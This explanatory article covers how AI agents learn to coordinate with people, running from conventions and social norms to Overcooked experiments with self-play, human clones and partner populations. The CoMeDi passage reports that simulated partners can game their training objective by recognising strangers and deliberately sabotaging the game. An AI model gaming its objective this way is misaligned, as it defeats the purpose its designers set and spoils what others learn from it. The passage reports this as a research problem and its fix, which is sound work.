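# How AI agents cooperate with people whose strategies and social norms differ

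## Why cooperating with people is harder than cooperating with copies

Research on human-AI cooperation deals with agents that share a task or a public space with people. An agent is a program or robot that observes its situation and chooses how to act, such as a self-driving car merging into a lane or a computer-controlled teammate in a video game. Researchers can train agents to work almost perfectly with one another, but the same agents often do poorly with people, who took no part in the training and have their own ways of doing things.

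The question grew out of work on teams of robots and programs. In most such teams, one group of developers writes every member and tunes them to fit together. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build a single agent that can join competent teammates it has never met, a problem called ad hoc teamwork. Their example was a cyclist who falls in a park in a foreign country, where strangers without a common language have to work out who phones for an ambulance and who knows first aid. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) made the problem part of a wider agenda that includes people and machines whose interests agree only in part. They ask what agents need in order to understand each other, communicate, make commitments and live under institutions, including social norms. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination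 Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) still describe coordination with people as a significant unsolved challenge.

### What training with copies optimises

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A reward is a number that the environment returns after each step, such as one point for every parcel delivered. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. When several agents share an environment, the outcome depends on all their actions, so a policy's value is defined only for a given partner. J(π, σ) denotes the average total reward when the agent follows policy π and its partner follows policy σ.

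In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so any failure comes from poor coordination rather than conflicting interests. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues give an example from traffic in which one driver wants to cross several lanes and another will make room, but only if the first moves along instead of staying in the gap. Both drivers can gain, but the first can cheat by staying there. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) distinguishes two motives for breaking this kind of deal. A player may defect out of greed, to earn more by exploiting a cooperative partner, or out of fear that the partner might defect.

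The usual way to train an agent for such games is self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. In the notation above, self-play searches for the π with the highest J(π, π). It does not take into account J(π, σ) for any other σ, which includes the strategy of any person.

An agent that coordinates perfectly with copies of itself can still fail with a stranger. For example, two walkers approach each other in a corridor, and each keeps to their own right or their own left. If both choose right or both choose left, they pass and each gets a point. Otherwise they block each other and get nothing. Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, will produce "always right" or "always left", depending on accidents early in training. Either rule scores 100% with a copy, but an agent that learned one scores zero with an agent that learned the other. Self-play scores don't reveal this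 failure. Researchers can detect it with a test called cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately to see whether they can coordinate.

Two other ways of getting a policy are common in this field. One is to find a best response, which is the policy π that maximises the reward J(π, σ) earned with a specified partner or set of partners σ. The other is behaviour cloning, which doesn't use reward. It uses records of human play to train a policy that predicts a person's next action from the situation.

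Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no practice rounds. Some papers use the term more narrowly. Dizdarević and colleagues, for example, reserve it for partners produced by the same training algorithm, and use "ad hoc teamplay" when the partner may come from anywhere. The distinction matters because an algorithm that produced agents that keep left in a corridor on every training run would pass the narrow test perfectly, but its agents would collide with anyone who keeps right.

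Stone and colleagues proposed a way to score ad hoc teamwork in which the result depends on the pool of potential teammates. An evaluator draws a team that can do the task from the pool, replaces one random member with the first candidate, and records the team's score, then does the same with the second candidate in that place. After many tasks and teams, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. If the pool consists of other programs, the procedure measures how well a candidate works with programs, which may differ from how well it works with people.

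### A mistake that helps and a mistake that hurts

Self-play has produced agents that beat or rival human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft, even though those agents did not play with people in training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that the agents still did well against humans because these games are competitive. They illustrate this with two small game trees. In each tree, the agent first moves left or right, and then the human moves left or right.

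One game tree is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The agent assumes that in each branch the human will choose the outcome that leaves the agent with less. That outcome is 3 on the right and lower on the left, so the agent goes right and expects 3. The human then mistakenly goes right too, and the agent gets 7.

The other tree is a common-payoff game. Its left branch contains a payoff of 8, and since the human also wants a high score, the agent assumes the human will choose it. The agent goes left, expecting 8. This time the human mistakenly goes left, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

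Assuming that the other player makes no errors is therefore safe in the zero-sum game but risky in the common-payoff game. In the zero-sum tree, the agent was guaranteed at least 3, since a human error could only raise its payoff, whereas in the common-payoff tree 8 was the most it could get. If the human slips with probability m, the agent's average is 3 + 4m in the competitive game and 8 − 7m in the cooperative one. A sensible agent would take m into account when choosing. Suppose the branch it passed over had offered a sure 5. Going for the 8 would then be the better bet only if m were below 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that has played only with well-trained copies has no useful estimate of m, because its copies hardly ever slip.

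Mixed teams of people and agents have done well at Dota and Capture the Flag, but this may not show that the agents coordinate well with people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage may come from the agent's individual ability and owe little to coordination. This conjecture is plausible, since a fast and accurate player can win games for a team that barely cooperates.

Calling a person's unexpected move a mistake assumes that the agent's plan was the right one. A person who goes left when the agent expected them to go right may be following a good plan that would have worked with another person. Self-play makes such mismatches more likely, because two copies can settle on signals that nobody else would understand. In the card game Hanabi, for example, agents developed private codes for hints.

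### Conventions and social norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969. It begins with coordination problems, where people gain from fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates them with two people who want to have dinner together, at Luigi's or at Fabio's, and do not mind which. They get 1 each if they meet and 0 if they do not. On Lewis's definition, a regularity R in the behaviour of a population is a convention if the following is common knowledge there, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on:

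- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer that all conform to some rival regularity R′, provided that at least all but one did, where nobody can follow R and R′ at once.

Driving on the right meets every condition on the list. The last clause makes a convention arbitrary. In this case, driving on the left would have worked just as well if people had started that way. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

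In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) places social norms in mixed-motive games, where self-interest conflicts with the rule. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on the condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, which she calls an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it and may be prepared to punish them if they do not.

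Her example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, if both defect they get 1 each, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Someone who cares only about these payoffs will always defect, because defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A person who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the outcomes differently, from best to worst: joint cooperation, joint defection, defecting on a cooperator, and being the lone cooperator. When two such people play, the game becomes a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and each player's choice depends on what she expects the other to do. A norm follower who is unsure whether the other player shares the norm will cooperate if she thinks it likely enough. If the other player defects,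 she lowers her estimate and may then defect herself.

An agent that learns from records of behaviour can find conventions there, because they exist only while people follow them, but it may miss norms, which can exist without visible compliance. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their leaking roofs at night so that nobody would offer help and put them in debt. A log of who helped whom would contain no trace of the norm of reciprocity that explained their behaviour. Prohibitions are also hard to detect. If a norm forbids staring at strangers, the data will contain little staring, but the agent can't tell from that alone whether a rule exists.

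Someone who breaks a convention fails to coordinate, often with no further consequences, but someone who breaks a norm may face anger, distrust or punishment even if they get the task done.

The line between conventions and norms is blurrier than the definitions suggest. An office's "dress-down Friday" is a fashion that people may ignore, while a gang may enforce its dress code as a test of loyalty. Traffic rules began as pure coordination, yet people blame reckless drivers because their crashes harm others. Lewis himself thought that conventions tend to become norms, since each person can see that the others want conformity. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, objects that a tendency is not enough, and that it is part of the nature of a convention that people ought to follow it. An engineer doesn't have to settle that dispute, but she does need to know whether the people around her agent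 will mind if it departs from what they usually do, and she can't learn this just by observing what they usually do.

### Five ways in which people differ

People differ in at least five ways, and a remedy for one kind of difference may do nothing for another. Knowing only that people are diverse therefore doesn't much help someone training an agent.

Skill is what a partner can do, and how quickly and reliably. An unskilled partner may share the agent's plan and still fail to carry it out. The agent should usually respond by taking on a different share of the work. Stone and colleagues describe a good footballer in a pick-up game with strangers, who plays in the centre of the field when the others are weaker and looks for a supporting role when they are better.

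Equally skilled partners can use different strategies. If one walker keeps right and another keeps left, neither has made an error. More training data from people who keep right will not help an agent cooperate with people who keep left. In practice, strategy can also depend on skill. Dizdarević and colleagues note that Hanabi players in one online community share many conventions, but mix and adapt them within a game depending on the players' skill.

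Preferences about how a task is done are harder to see, because they need not affect the score. Suppose two people cook dinner and one of them likes to do the chopping. If the other one chops, dinner is just as good, but the first cook has lost something the score doesn't measure. Bicchieri gives a simple game of this form, in which two people want to spend the day together, but one prefers golf and the other prefers the opera. Being together is worth 1 to the person who gave way and 2 to the other, and being apart is worth 0 to both. So a task with a common score is not strictly a common-payoff game if one partner cares how the points are earned.

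Norms belong to groups. A cook can give up the chopping as a favour and nobody else need care, but a person cannot waive a norm so easily, because others hold them to it. An agent can therefore learn something about a stranger's norms from the stranger's group, but it can also go badly wrong by applying one group's norms in another. Bicchieri gives the example of personal space. Cultures differ in how close is too close, but in any of them a person who stands too close comes across as hostile.

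People also change over time as they learn the task, get tired, and respond to what the agent does. Stone and colleagues observe that if a teammate's strategy is fixed, the agent should simply learn it and play the best response, but that even this simplest setting becomes complicated once the teammate adapts too. Stone and Kraus analysed a problem that shows one reason why. A teacher and a learner take turns choosing among three slot machines and add up their winnings. The teacher knows how well each machine pays. The learner doesn't know this, can use only the two worse machines, and always picks the one with the best average so far.

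When a partner is learning, an action has value for what it teaches as well as for what it earns. In an invented example, the machines pay 10, 8 and 4 on average, and the learner sticks to the worst one because of a single unlucky payout of 3 from the middle one. If the teacher were playing alone, it would always choose the machine that pays 10. Playing the middle machine once means giving up 2 points, but a typical payout of 8 raises the learner's average for that machine to 5.5. The learner then switches to it and gains about 4 points in every later round.

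Stone and colleagues' list of teammate characteristics covers what teammates can sense and do, how they decide, learn and communicate, and what they already know. It omits preferences and norms because their setting assumes that all teammates have the same goals. Much of what makes people difficult partners arises when that assumption fails.

### The corridor with numbers

Now suppose that 60% of the people in the corridor always pass on the right and 40% always pass on the left. There is then no convention in Lewis's sense. This might happen at an airport where travellers from two countries meet.

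An agent that always goes right gets past 60% of people smoothly, while one that learned to go left in self-play gets past 40%, although both score perfectly with their own copies.

Another agent copies the population by going right 60% of the time and left 40% of the time, at random. It succeeds when both go right, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or both go left, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total of 52%. If the agent instead goes right with probability q, it succeeds with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1, where it succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that cannot tell people apart should therefore always pick the more common side. The copying agent does worse because it switches sides at random, as no individual in the population does.

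A third agent watches the person's first step and goes to the matching side. If it reads the step correctly nine times in ten, it passes smoothly with 90 of 100 people: 54 of the 60 who keep right and 36 of the 40 who keep left.

Imitating people, responding to them and adapting to them are thus three different aims, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another. Before the next person takes a step, the best forecast is a 60% chance that they keep right and a 40% chance that they keep left. Predicting that everyone will keep right is a terrible forecast, because it rules out something that happens 40% of the time. But an agent choosing how to walk does better by always keeping right than by copying the 60/40 mixture. A good copy of human behaviour can still serve as a practice partner for another agent, or as a human proxy, a trained model that stands in for a person when researchers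 test an agent. A fixed response suits encounters that end before the partner has revealed anything. Adapting requires a sufficiently reliable signal. If the agent read first steps correctly only 55% of the time, it would do better to ignore them and always keep right, which works 60% of the time.

The line between responding and adapting depends on what the agent can observe. The agent that observes a person's first steps is also playing a best response to the same population. It has one more piece of information, but it still assumes the person won't change.

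Real walkers also react to each other's first steps. If two walkers start on mismatched sides and both always give way, they will keep blocking each other. If each gives way with probability one half, exactly one of them moves half the time, so half of the remaining standoffs end at each step. And if people always give way to someone who plainly holds a line, the stubborn agent that scored 60% will pass almost everyone. The 60/40 split describes how people walk before they have seen what the agent does, so a designer cannot use it to predict how many will give way.

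## Overcooked: training with a model copied from human play

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested their argument against self-play in a cooking game. They trained a model to copy recorded human players, then trained an agent with that model as its partner. Much of the later work on cooperation with people either builds on this experiment or tries to improve on its results. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of papers on zero-shot coordination in the same game at over 700.

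### The game and its kitchens

The game is a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry the dish to a serving counter. Both players get 20 points for each soup served. At every timestep, each player chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the tile in front of the cook. For example, the cook might take an onion from a dispenser or put one on a counter.

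Carroll and colleagues built five kitchens, each with its own coordination problem. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, later repeated the experiment with a similar set:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook in a separate room, where they can make soup alone. One room has its ingredients far from the pots but a serving counter close by, and the other room has the reverse. The team does best if each cook takes on the work that their room makes easy.
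- Coordination Ring is a tight loop. The cooks can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose differently.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. One can only pass ingredients and dishes across a counter, while the other cooks and serves.
- Counter Circuit is a loop around a long table. A cook can carry onions all the way round, but the team does better by passing them across the table, which may not occur to both players.

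The experiment leaves out the problem of finding out what a person wants. *Human-AI Collaboration*, a blog post by a co-author of the study, presents the study as part of a larger problem in which a person and an agent pursue a goal that only the person knows. Learning the goal and learning to coordinate at the same time is very hard with current methods, so the researchers gave the agent the goal and studied only coordination.

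### Two clones and an agent

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 timesteps. They threw out games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. This left only 12 games for Forced Coordination and 15 to 17 for each other kitchen.

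They then split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and used behaviour cloning to train a separate model on each half. The agent trained with one model, the training clone, and was tested with the other, the human proxy, which it had never played with in training. With so little data, a model would have struggled to learn from the raw grid, so the researchers instead gave each model 64 hand-picked features of the situation, such as the distance to the nearest onion or to the other cook. From these features, a small neural network estimated how likely a person was to take each of the six actions.

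The agent then had to find a best response to the training clone. Because the clone's policy never changes, an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can solve this problem by treating the clone's moves as part of the environment, like the cooking time of the soup.

An agent that trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook well and let the clone earn the points. An untrained agent that wanders about gets in the clone's way, so it can improve the score by staying idle and may never discover that helping properly would improve it more. Carroll and colleagues therefore started with pure self-play and gradually replaced it with training alongside the clone. In Cramped Room, for example, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 timesteps, and the share of self-play then fell linearly to zero at 3 million. They skipped the self-play stage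 in Forced Coordination, where the team can't score unless both cooks work.

Several other agents served as comparisons. One trained only in self-play. Another came from population-based training, in which three agents practised with each other and the weakest was repeatedly replaced by a copy of the best with slightly altered training settings. A planning agent calculated the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. The imitation agent was the clone from training, now playing as one of the cooks.

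The researchers also trained a "gold standard" agent with the human proxy, the same partner it would meet in the test. If this agent scores higher than the one that practised with the training clone, the difference is the score lost by practising with a slightly wrong model.

### Scores with the human proxy

In test games of 400 timesteps, agents trained by self-play or population-based training scored very well with partners trained the same way, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even the imitation agent. The agent that had trained with the clone did better than both and came closer to the gold standard. The gold standard scored lower than self-play agents did with each other, because the proxy makes human-like mistakes that limit the score of any team it plays in.

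Moreira-Kanaley (2022), in *Smart Team Play*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reran these agents in two of the kitchens. The thesis gives these average points per game with the human proxy:

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68 | 57 |
| Population-based training | 70 | 110 |
| Imitation (the training clone) | 127 | 59 |
| Trained with the clone | 129 | 127 |

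The agents from population-based training earned 200 and 207 points when paired with each other, or about ten soups. In Asymmetric Advantages, they therefore lost about two thirds of their score when the partner changed. These figures come from only three training runs per kitchen, but the ranking broadly matches the original study's.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent and the proxy together earned 68 points in 400 timesteps, less than a rough estimate of what one person could earn alone. When Carroll and colleagues filtered the human games, they put that figure at about 280 points in 1,200 timesteps, or about 93 in 400.

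Training with the clone improved on simply copying people much more in Coordination Ring than in Asymmetric Advantages. In Coordination Ring, the trained agent scored 127, more than double the imitation agent's 59. Two clones evidently get in each other's way there, and an agent trained with one can learn to go around it. In Asymmetric Advantages, the trained agent scored only 2 points more than the imitation agent. The cooks can't collide in that kitchen and each can make soup alone, so a decent copy of a human cook already does well. Carroll and colleagues also found that, from one of the two starting positions, the trained agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner.

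### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants online to test the agents with real people. Each participant played all five kitchens with an agent trained by one of three methods: self-play, population-based training, or training with the clone. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, its lead was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). In Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

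The advantage was smaller than with the proxy, however, and the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the agents' error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens. The researchers had also removed 41 games before the analysis. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, but in many, the participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these people, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see what would break it. With the removed games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well the agent works with people who want to make soup, but a deployed agent would also encounter people who don't.

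Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because people, unlike the proxy, adapt to their partner. In Cramped Room, an agent trained in self-play always takes the same route to the serving counter after picking up a soup, even if a person is standing in the way. People soon notice this and stay clear, but the proxy never learns to. Such adjustments mostly help the self-play agents, whose habits are the most rigid, so a test with a fixed proxy exaggerates how badly those agents do with people. Part of the difference may also come from the training settings, which the researchers improved after the user study. They updated the simulated results but did not repeat the study, so the agents that people played with differed slightly from those in the simulations.

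### Why a poor model of people still helped

The clone predicted the participants' moves much less well than it predicted the proxy's, as expected, since the clone and the proxy learned from the same pool of players by the same method. Practising with the clone still helped because self-play uses a far worse model of the partner, a copy of the agent itself. Carroll and colleagues checked how much probability each model gave to the actions people took. The clones were decent predictors, while the agents from self-play and population-based training were poor ones and often confidently wrong.

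A partner model can get some steps wrong and still be good enough for training a best response, as long as it gives the agent practice in the situations that matter. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, whereas people used both. An agent from self-play would therefore stand and wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. Suppose, in an invented example, that people choose the bottom pot half the time and the clone chooses it 30% of the time. The clone is inaccurate, but it still gives the agent plenty of practice with a partner at the bottom pot, whereas a self-play copy that never chooses that pot gives none. The self-play score J(π, π) averages only over situations that the two copies reach, so the agent's behavior in any other situation doesn't affect the score.

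The agents differed in a similar way in Coordination Ring. For any given part of the task, those from self-play and population-based training usually expected everyone to circle in one direction. When a person came the other way, the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with the clone could both lead and follow. It insisted on the shorter route when carrying a dish to collect a soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

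Carroll and colleagues doubt that the clone helps only by exposing the agent to more situations. If it did, any erratic partner might work as well, and the human data would be unnecessary. But population-based training should also have exposed agents to more variety, and it failed in the same way as self-play. Planning agents can act from any situation because they make a new plan at each step, yet they too did much worse with the proxy than with each other.

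The argument from population-based training is weak, though, because the population had only three agents and they had practised with each other. Strouse and colleagues used a population of 32 and tested their agents with 114 people. Their clone-trained agent again beat self-play (p < 0.001), but it did not deliver significantly more soups than an agent from the larger population, which had used no human data. An agent trained with a wider range of simulated partners beat both. Their clones learned from only five recorded games per kitchen, split in half, so the method might have done better with more data. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute all of the gain in the original study to the clone's resemblance to people.

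The two agents delivered about the same number of soups, but participants significantly preferred the one trained with the clone to the one from the population (p = 0.003).

### Where the clone fails

Early versions of the clone sometimes got stuck, for example when two of them kept walking into each other. Behaviour cloning is prone to this because the model learns only from situations that people got into, and people rarely push against another cook for long. The clone therefore has few examples to draw on when it is stuck, and may repeat the same useless action forever. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made it take a random action after three timesteps in the same place.

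In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones played poorly even without such jams. Two clones together scored well below an average person there, although most clones matched one in the other three kitchens. Strouse and colleagues found the same pattern with their own recordings. In both difficult kitchens, good play relies on passing things across a counter, which helps only if the other cook picks them up. A model with no memory and only six to eight games to learn from may never learn this. Carroll and colleagues attribute their trained agent's weaker results in these two kitchens to the poor clones.

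A wrong model hurt a planner even more. Carroll and colleagues built a planning agent that used a clone to predict its partner's next moves. When they gave it the exact model of the proxy, it did better than the planner that expected its partner to follow the best joint plan. When they gave it the training clone instead, it often got stuck and earned little or nothing. To keep the calculation manageable, they had made the clones always take their most likely action. If the planner waits for the proxy to step aside, as the training clone would have done, and the proxy stays where it is, nothing has changed at the next timestep, so both do the same again until the game ends. The agent that learned by trial and error did better with the same wrong model, perhaps because the clone it practised with sometimes acted at random, so the agent could not rely on any one prediction.

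The most basic weakness is that a single clone has to represent every player. Suppose that half of all players always go clockwise round Coordination Ring and the other half always go anticlockwise. A clone trained on all of them will go either way with probability one half. Since it has no memory, it chooses afresh each time it could turn round. After four such choices, the probability that it has kept to one direction is 2 × (½)⁴, or one in eight, whereas every real player has done so. An agent that practises with this clone learns that a partner's past direction doesn't predict the next one, which is wrong for every person it will meet. The actual clones were more consistent than this, since their input included the direction in which each cook was facing. But they had no way to represent that one player is consistently slow and another likes to do the serving.

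*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the paths of cloned models with those of the people in the original recordings, and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human play in any of the three layouts examined (Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit). This limits testing as well as training, because an agent can score well with a clone and still fail with people whose style the clone lacks. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports a similar gap and replaces the single clone with a model that can generate many different partners.

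Carroll and colleagues had already proposed training with several human models, which need not be individually accurate as long as together they cover what people do. According to Strouse and colleagues, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) found that agents trained with several clones worked better with unfamiliar agents than those trained with one. Carroll and colleagues also wondered whether an agent trained in many kitchens would learn more general habits of coordination, so that even self-play might suffice. Later methods took up both ideas, training agents with varied partners and, more recently, in many kitchens.

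## Overcooked: training with many simulated partners and in many kitchens

An agent that trained with one copied cook has practised with only one of the many ways people play. Most later methods for Overcooked therefore train the agent with a partner population, a set of simulated partners meant to prepare it for strangers. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* states the goal as a best response to the distribution of policies that people follow. Nobody knows this distribution, so researchers have to simulate a substitute, and they disagree about what it should be.

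### Partners from different training runs and different stages of training

Strouse and colleagues built their partners from self-play alone. The first stage of their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents separately in the same kitchen. The agents differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of their networks, but they still develop different habits, such as which way they go round a loop. The researchers save each agent three times: before training, when it acts more or less at random; when it reaches half of its final score; and at the end. This produces 96 partners of very different skill. The weaker ones require no extra training because they are earlier versions of the fully trained agents.

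In the second stage, a new agent learns a best response to the whole pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent can't train them to accept its habits and has to fit in with theirs. In ordinary population training, all the agents keep learning and each scores higher by matching the others, so they drift towards a single way of playing. The new agent's network also has a memory, so it can take into account what a partner has done so far in the game.

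The researchers tested how much the early versions mattered by leaving them out. They also tried varying the partners' networks, some of which had a memory or were much wider than others. The agents earned these average deliveries in games of 540 timesteps:

| Partners in training | With the human proxy | With unfamiliar self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
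| Final versions, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three versions, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Training with the early versions improved the score with untrained partners, as expected. It also more than doubled the score with the human proxy and raised the score with skilled self-play agents by more than half. This is probably because an agent that has trained only with experts has never had to work with a slow or unreliable partner.

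In the study with 114 participants, a game of 300 timesteps lasted one minute, so a person who paused for a second to think stood still for five timesteps. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved. Agents trained through self-play would hardly have encountered partners who behaved this way.

Each participant played 20 games with a shuffled series of agents and kitchens, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. Averaged over the kitchens, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with a clone (p < 0.001 for each). The Fictitious Co-Play agent did at least as well as the others in every kitchen, and participants preferred it to each of them (p < 0.05). A version trained without the early checkpoints did significantly worse with people, as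 it had in simulation.

The recordings give some idea of why. The agent moved in 35% of timesteps, and it moved more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite pot 55.5% of the time, close to the figure of about 57% for people, while the other agents mostly stuck to one pot.

However, changing the random seed can only produce partners with habits that self-play generates. Suppose half of all people go anticlockwise round a kitchen, but only 5% of self-play runs end that way. The chance that 32 runs include no anticlockwise partner is 0.95³², or about 19%. If a strategy scores slightly worse than its rivals, self-play may eliminate it in every run, however many seeds are used. Strouse and colleagues expect that more complex games could require an unrealistically large population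 of partners.

### Rewarding partners for being different

An obvious remedy is to reward the partners for differing. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (2021) does this with a bonus. As Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, write the objective, the partners maximise the average of

Σ γᵗ (rₜ + α H(π̄(· | sₜ))).

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward at timestep t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and π̄ is the average of all the partners' action probabilities in situation sₜ. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, and α sets the size of the bonus. With two partners, the entropy is 1 bit if one always goes left and the other always goes right, because the average is 50/50, and zero if both always go right.

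But two partners who each toss a coin also average 50/50 and get the same bonus, even though they are identical. Zhang and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting the average entropy of the individual partners from the entropy of their average policy. This gives 1 bit for the pair with opposite habits and zero for the two coin-tossers. Across the five standard kitchens, eight partners trained with the entropy bonus scored 0.336 on this measure, only slightly above the 0.309 for partners from Fictitious Co-Play. In Forced Coordination they scored lower, at 0.200 against 0.281, and two of the eight were almost the same (0.005).

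Partners can act differently without needing different help from an agent. For example, an agent can help two cooks in the same way even if they take different routes to the same pot. CoMeDi, which Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh introduced in 2023, therefore measures how different partners are by how badly they work together. If two competent cooks fail as a pair, they probably follow incompatible conventions. CoMeDi trains each new partner to score high with a copy of itself and low with the partners already in the population.

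A partner can exploit this objective by recognising when it is playing with a stranger and then sabotaging the game to score low, for example by refusing to put down the dish. Practising with such partners teaches an agent little about cooperating with people who are trying to make soup. CoMeDi counters this with "mixed play". The new partner plays the start of a game partly with its copy and partly with an earlier partner. Two copies of the new partner then continue from the resulting state of the kitchen, and training rewards them for scoring well, so a partner that stops cooking whenever the game looks unfamiliar loses points.

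The safeguard can also remove useful partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* introduces Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version of Counter Circuit in which cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. A cook making onion soup and one making tomato soup can together leave the kitchen in a state that nobody can fix. Mixed play penalises such states, so CoMeDi tends not to keep both cooks. Its population never learned to use tomatoes, and the agent trained with it did poorly with people in that kitchen, although participants had rated the same method highly in the ordinary Counter Circuit.

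### Partners with preferences of their own

Apart from such bonuses, all these partners are rewarded for delivering as much soup as possible. People may also care about how they do the work. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduced Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which gives a simulated partner a reward that the agent cannot observe. This reward is a weighted sum of events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. Different weights produce partners with different preferences, and the final agent trains with a pool that includes them.

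For example, a cook might get 20 points for each soup but dislike handling onions. If she loses 5 points for each onion she picks up, she still gains 5 points from a three-onion soup, so she will make it alone if necessary. If she loses 8 points per onion, each soup she makes alone leaves her 4 points worse off, so she will stop making it alone. But she will still fetch a dish and serve the soup if the agent brings the onions. An agent that has practised with such a partner can learn to bring them. Practice with unskilled partners might instead teach it to do all the work itself.

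This approach is limited because somebody has to list the events that people might care about, and simulated partners can't have preferences about anything the list leaves out.

### Generating partners from recorded games

Any pool contains a limited number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* replaces the pool with a model that can generate as many partners as training requires. The method, called GAMMA, trains this model on recorded games played by people or simulated partners.

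The model is a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder reads a whole game and summarises how one cook played in a short list of numbers, z. A decoder uses z and the game so far to predict the cook's next action. Training maximises

Σ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) − β KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rises when the decoder gives more probability to the actions the cook actually took, so z has to capture what distinguished that cook. In the second term, q is the encoder's estimate of z, N(0, I) is a standard bell curve in each dimension, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. This penalty, weighted by β, keeps the z values of the recorded cooks close together around zero. Without it, a randomly chosen z might fall far from that of any recorded cook and produce nonsense.

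To train a cooperative agent, GAMMA draws a new z for each game and keeps it fixed, so each generated cook, unlike the single clone, keeps the same style throughout. The model can also produce players whose styles fall between those of recorded players. A z between those of a slow cook and a fast cook might produce a cook of medium speed, although such mixtures aren't guaranteed to resemble real people.

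Researchers can steer the model with a small amount of human data. They encode recorded human games, compute the average z, and draw new partners from a bell curve centred there instead of at zero. They also train the model a little further on these games. The shift by itself reflects only the average, so if half the people are at −2 on some dimension and half are at +2, the centre stays at zero on that dimension.

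In a study with 80 people on Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA improved on the population methods that supplied its training data. With partners from Maximum Entropy Population-based training, for instance, the average score on Multi-strategy Counter rose from 64 to 88. But GAMMA could not make up for strategies missing from its data. The CoMeDi population had no cooks who used tomatoes, and GAMMA produced none when it was trained on that population's games.

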